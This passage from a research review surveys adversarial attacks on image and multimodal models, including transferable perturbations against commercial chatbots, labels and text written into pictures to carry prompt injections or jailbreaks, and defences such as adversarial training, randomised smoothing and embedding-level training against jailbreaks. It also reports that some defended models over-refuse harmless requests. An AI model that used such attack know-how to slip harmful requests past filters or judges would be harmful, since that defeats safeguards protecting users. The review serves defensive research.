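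Methods differ mainly in how they avoid fitting the open encoders too closely. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) weakens the finest detail in the gradient before each step, because that detail tends to be specific to one encoder. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) varies the brightness and colour balance during the search, much as the turtle's designers did. The paper reports that its attack beats earlier ones on both open and closed models.

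Yuan and colleagues tested their attack on 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. Each model described both the altered picture and the target picture, and GPT-4o rated how similar the two descriptions were. A rating above 0.5 counted as success, so the descriptions didn't have to match closely. The attack improved on earlier ones most clearly on Anthropic's models.

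*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of complete and partial success against commercial models, using altered pictures uploaded through their ordinary web pages. The models described a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants. But when the researchers tried to make a bird pass for scissors, the descriptions only shifted towards "metallic or scissor-like features". These selected examples don't give a success rate, but they show that some perturbations survive the processing that a public website applies.

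Newer versions of a model can be easier to attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The difference is much larger for *PHANTOM* (2026), a collection of jailbreaks that combine pictures and text. Depending on the category, 0.7% to 17% of its attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 21% to 61% on Opus 4.7. A jailbreak's success depends on the model's restrictions as well as how it processes images, so changes in either could explain the rise.

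*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found the opposite pattern in small OpenAI models. It altered both pictures and their captions, then asked models whether the two matched. GPT-5 Nano and Mini resisted these attacks better than GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini. Among open models, three earlier attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on LLaVA-Mistral-7B, but only 50% to 67% of the time on two versions of Qwen2.5-VL. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the name and version of the target model.

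### Words written in the picture

An attacker can also write on the object. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a written label could change how CLIP classified a picture. In their best-known example, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients. The label is plainly visible, but a person who reads it still recognizes the apple.

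According to *QuISE* (2026), later researchers traced the effect to CLIP's encoder, which mixes up written and visual concepts. CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. A photograph of a shop sign saying "bakery" probably has a caption about a bakery, so treating a written word as evidence of the thing it names would have helped CLIP find the right caption.

The weakness is common in newer models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, which tested 99 models that take both pictures and text and found that misleading words reduced their accuracy by 26% on average. Words added by software had much the same effect as handwritten ones, so researchers can study the problem without photographing handwritten labels. *Not What You Asked For* itself uses printed stickers to attack a household robot, which could pick up the wrong object if it misreads a label. It also describes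 SceneTAP, an attack that uses a language model to choose words and positions that look natural in the scene.

An attacker can also raise a picture's score by adding text to it. When Wang and colleagues overlaid pictures with their captions in faint text, LLaVA's average match score rose by 7.9 points, but Qwen2.5-VL's rose by only 0.6. The attack did not require access to either model.

Words in an image can also be instructions, so a picture can carry a prompt injection or a jailbreak. The image is then another way to deliver text, and a filter that checks only typed messages may miss it.

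*Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) measures how much putting a harmful request in an image changes an attack's success rate. It gives GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-VL the same requests as text and as images, then subtracts the success rate for text from the rate for images. If a model complied with 30% of the images and 20% of the typed requests, the gap would be 10 percentage points. A negative gap would mean that attacks succeeded less often with images than with text.

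Deciding what counts as an error is harder with labels than with pixel noise. A person who sees a closed tin labelled "tomatoes" will say that it contains tomatoes, and a model that ignored the label would be less useful. The same label on an apple is irrelevant because the fruit is in view. In both cases, the model has to read the words and work out whether they describe the object.

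## Defences in images, speech and text

Cleaning the input is harder for photographs than for text with hidden characters, so most defences for images change the model instead. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

### Training on attacked pictures

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make. Mądry and colleagues write this as:

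> minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's optimisation problem, and the defender chooses the parameters θ to keep this worst loss low. If the worst loss for a picture were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could change the label the model gives it, whatever method the attacker used.

Nobody can compute the worst loss exactly, so the training program approximates it. For each batch of pictures, it attacks the pictures with projected gradient descent from a random starting point, then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. On CIFAR-10 the attack took seven steps, so each batch needed roughly eight gradient computations instead of one.

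Adversarial training needs a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large budget, the networks learned to handle only the narrow range of images that this method produces and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large, because a simple boundary that separates the images may still cut through the box of allowed changes around each one. Small networks trained against the stronger attack gave every image the same label, although they could learn the ordinary task.

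Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The same large network classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly after ordinary training but 87.3% after adversarial training, so its error rate more than doubled. Under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained network was still 45.8% accurate, while an ordinary network would be close to zero. Attacks made without access to its parameters were less effective. Its accuracy was 64.2% against perturbations built on a separately trained copy and 86.0% against those built on an ordinary network.

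Later researchers improved on this with larger networks and more training pictures, many of them artificially generated. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares such networks using AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a record at the time.

### Noise with a guarantee

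A network that survives every known attack may still fail against the next one. Randomised smoothing offers a proof instead. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f and build a new classifier g, which outputs the label that f gives most often when the picture has random noise on it:

> g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + noise) = c )

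The noise changes each pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. In practice, a program classifies many noisy copies of the picture and counts how many copies receive each label.

A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't change much. Suppose the winning class gets at least a share p_A of the votes, and no other class gets more than p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that no perturbation with a Euclidean size below R can change the winner:

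> R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. If σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and the vote is 90% to 10%, R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A vote of 99% to 1% would raise R to 1.16.

To prove this for two classes, Cohen and colleagues look for the easiest classifier to attack among those that fit the observed vote. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation, and a perturbation of size d lowers its winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a perturbation of 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to about 61%, which is still a majority, and one of 0.64 lowers it to 50%. Every other classifier with the same vote does at least as well. The proof assumes nothing about f beyond the vote, so it covers attacks not yet invented and networks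 of any size.

On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for each radius scored as follows:

| Euclidean radius | Correct, with a guarantee | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise widens the radius but hides more of the picture, so ordinary accuracy falls. The program estimates the votes by sampling, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but the tester can make that chance as small as they like by taking more samples. A certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so a picture that g mislabels can have one too. The table excludes such pictures.

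These radii are small for attacks that change the whole picture. A radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 levels to one pixel value or 8 levels to 1,000 pixel values, but changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels moves it a distance of 1.74. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by a single level, as in the attack on the panda, gives a distance of about 1.5, so a certificate with a radius of 1.0 would not have covered that attack.

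### How published defences failed

Many defences without proofs looked strong only because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference whose designers claimed they resisted white-box attacks. Seven of these spoiled the gradient that an attacker follows, which made adversarial examples harder to find but did not remove them. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the limits the designers had set on the attacker.

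One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten places, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.67 gives the same row, so the measured slope is zero and gradient descent cannot tell which way to change the pixel. Combined with adversarial training, thermometer encoding had scored 80% on CIFAR-10 in its designers' tests. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's answer and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, much as Carlini and Wagner had dealt with MP3 compression. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. The network remained vulnerable to strong attacks because its designers had trained it against a weak one.

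Another defence resized each ImageNet picture by a random amount and added a random border. Its designers' best attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they thought it computationally impossible to attack all the random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, which needs only a sample of those choices at each step. Their attack cut accuracy to 0% and made the classifier give every picture the wrong label they had chosen, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. They knew how the defence drew its random changes but not which ones it would draw.

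Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is merely hiding its gradients. For example, attacks without the model's parameters may work better than attacks with them, or a larger budget may not help the attacker. The tests on Llama 3.2 Vision showed the second sign.

Mądry's adversarial training was one of the two defences without this fault. Athalye and colleagues measured its accuracy under attack at 47% and could not disprove its designers' claims. But they warn that a network trained only against attacks that limit the maximum change to any pixel has limited protection against attacks that use other distance measures.

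### Random noise on newer models

Eight years later, random input changes looked useful again. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked LLaVA with a budget of 8 levels and reduced its average accuracy on questions about pictures from 54.5% to zero. Adding random noise to each attacked picture before the model processed it raised accuracy to about that of models with hardened encoders. The noise reduced accuracy only slightly on unaltered pictures.

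They call this a black-box setting, although the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients and is unaware only of what happens to the picture afterwards. The result for such an attacker doesn't conflict with the broken defences. An attack optimised for exact pixel values is fragile, as OpenAI's first altered cat was. Malik and colleagues measured a similar effect inside LLaVA, where noise raised the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of attacked and original pictures from 0.53 to 0.71.

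In their other test, Malik and colleagues let the attacker average over many noisy copies, the method that had defeated random resizing, and the noise still helped considerably. This is harder to reconcile with the earlier failures, but there are two plausible reasons. The noise may have offered some real protection, because an attack that must survive many views needs a larger perturbation for the same effect, and the budget stayed at 8 levels. The attack may also have been too weak, since Malik and colleagues concede that the benefit doesn't extend to attackers who adapt fully to the defence.

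Randomised smoothing guarantees the result of a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, but only within a radius far too small for these attacks. LLaVA's encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so changing every pixel value by 8 levels out of 255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 18, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Adding noise is therefore an easy way to hinder attackers who don't expect it, but developers can't rely on it once attackers know about it.

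### Whether people see the same picture

A change to an image within the size limit can still alter what a person sees. Mądry and colleagues tested their digit classifier against changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 4.5 and noted that changes this large could confuse even a person.

Smaller changes can affect people too. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues showed volunteers pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two classes. The volunteers chose a class more often when an attack built on neural networks had perturbed the picture towards it. Anyone with more time could still see what the picture showed, so this result mainly concerns first impressions.

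Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in 2023. They perturbed the same photograph towards two different classes, such as "cat" and "truck", and asked people which version looked more like a cat. People picked the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels. The forced choice reveals a slight leaning and doesn't show that anybody mistook the pictured object for a cat. The pictures were still adversarial examples under the usual definition, but the result is evidence against the idea that people can't perceive the patterns networks use.

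Bartoldson and colleagues found a more serious problem with the benchmark when they asked people to label attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study, they estimated that people would get only about 90% of attacked test pictures right, because some no longer matched their original labels. Their forecasts for ever larger networks also levelled off at about 90%. If these estimates are right, their network's 74% is about 16 percentage points below what people can do, and a perfect score would require giving some pictures labels that people think no longer fit. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, so the same budget may do less damage to the content of a large photograph.

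### Hardened encoders

Adversarial training carries over to multimodal models most easily through the image encoder. Developers can harden the encoder once and then connect it to a language model. Malik and colleagues compared several versions of LLaVA on questions about pictures, with a budget of 8 levels and an attack that combined several rounds:

| Version of LLaVA | No attack | Under attack |
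|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP encoder | 54.5% | 0% |
| Standard encoder, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 36.5% | 0% |
| CLIP encoder hardened afterwards (FARE) | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Encoder trained on attacked pictures and captions from the start | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Adversarial training of LLaVA with the standard encoder made the model worse on ordinary images and gave no protection against attacks. It helped only when the encoder was already robust. An encoder made robust using only ImageNet labels also did poorly, which suggests that the captions mattered.

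FARE keeps the hardened encoder's embeddings close to CLIP's, so developers can swap the encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest. Malik and colleagues argue that this restriction limits how robust the encoder can become. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the restriction in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, but their training pulls the embedding of an attacked picture towards the embedding of a full caption as well as the original encoder's embedding of the clean picture. They report better results than FARE on classification, captioning and question answering, but the attacks they illustrate have a budget of only 2 levels.

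### What carries over to speech

A sound recording is a list of numbers, so adversarial training and the smoothing proof both apply to it in principle, but changes of equal Euclidean size can sound very different. In one second of sound with 16,000 samples, a single click at half of full volume has a size of 0.5 on a scale where full volume is 1. Changing every sample by 0.4% of full volume has about the same size but produces only a faint hiss. Loud speech can also mask a change that would be obvious in a pause. A guarantee with a fixed radius would therefore cover some audible changes and exclude some inaudible ones.

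Smoothing also requires one output to win a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. A recogniser that sorts clips into ten words can take such a vote, but one that transcribes sentences may give a slightly different transcript for each copy, so that none has a majority.

Adding random noise to speech without taking a vote over the outputs has the same weakness as it does in images. Carlini and Wagner made their attack survive the noise by using louder perturbations.

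### Training language models on changed embeddings

Adversarial training searches a set of allowed changes to an input, but researchers have not agreed on such a set for text. Even when defenders pick one, such as adding any 20 tokens to a request, finding the most effective attack for each training example takes too much computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) therefore alter the embeddings of the request's tokens instead of the tokens themselves, shifting each embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size over ten gradient steps. The altered embeddings generally match no real text, but the researchers hope that a model trained to resist them will also resist real jailbreaks.

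The training lowers this loss:

> −log P(refusal | x + δ) + log P(harmful answer | x + δ) − log P(good answer | ordinary question)

Here x is a harmful request and δ is the change to its embeddings that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first two terms make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The third term uses ordinary conversations to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

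Training this way took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on token attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and report that the protection extended to attacks in real text, in some cases stopping every attack of a given kind. They also found that R2D2 often refused harmless requests. Earlier tests had not revealed this because they measured usefulness without the formatting a chatbot normally receives.

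*MIXAT* (2025) tests these methods against a wider range of attacks. Its own method starts from a persuasive paraphrase of the harmful request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, so the search begins from text that somebody might really send. A costlier variant adds token attacks. The results for Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot, show how narrow the protection from a single kind of training can be:

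| Training | Paraphrases succeeded | Token search succeeded | At least one attack succeeded | Score for answering harmless questions that sound harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Token attacks (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embedding perturbations | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Paraphrases with embedding perturbations | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
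| The same with token attacks added | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 stopped every token attack, the kind it had trained on, but nearly two-thirds of the paraphrases still worked. The defence also lowered the score in the fourth column of figures, much as defending image models lowered their accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. The drop was far larger on another model, Llama3-8B, where the mixed training cut this score from 98.0% to 40.0%.

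The column for at least one successful attack is the most informative, because a real attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. Athalye and colleagues had recommended counting this way for images. The attack figures are multiples of 2.5 percentage points, which fits a test of 40 requests, so 15% probably means six requests.

### What counts as success for a language model

Someone testing a defence on CIFAR-10 knows the right label for each picture and the largest change the attacker may make. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on language models no longer has either. A jailbreak can be any text, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Non-experts often can't tell whether dangerous-sounding instructions would work.

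Researchers therefore often use another language model to judge the answers, which introduces new errors. Some judges count anything other than a refusal as harmful. An attack may also fool both the target and the judge, so that the judge labels a harmful answer harmless. A developer could build the judge into the defence and block whatever it flags. The defence would then get a perfect score, but the model would be no safer against attacks that the judge misses.

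Finding the worst case is also harder in text. Automatic searches find stronger attacks on images than people do, but according to Rando and colleagues, people still beat automatic searches on language models, using tricks such as role play or a long conversation. Such attacks are hard to generate by the thousand for training. When the target is a commercial chatbot, the company may change it without notice, and then nobody can repeat the test.

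By these standards, the 15% for mixed training is weaker evidence than Mądry's 45.8%, because it measures how a few known methods did on a few dozen requests, and an attacker could try a different method.

Rando and colleagues also respond to several objections to their argument. One is that small perturbation budgets were always a toy problem, so the new difficulty may just mean that researchers have turned to real security. They don't dispute this, but say that a realistic problem is still hard to measure. Another is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a classifier must sometimes answer "guacamole", whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden question into innocent ones. A third is that newer models are harder to attack. They say this may well be true of typical attacks, but that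 the best attacks still work on most models.

They recommend that researchers who want to understand the problem, rather than expose a particular danger, return to narrow questions with exact definitions. Work on CIFAR-10 gives this advice some support, because accuracy under attack rose from about 46% to 74% in seven years and anyone could check the claims, including those that turned out to be false. But such work can be slow, and even this small problem remains unsolved.
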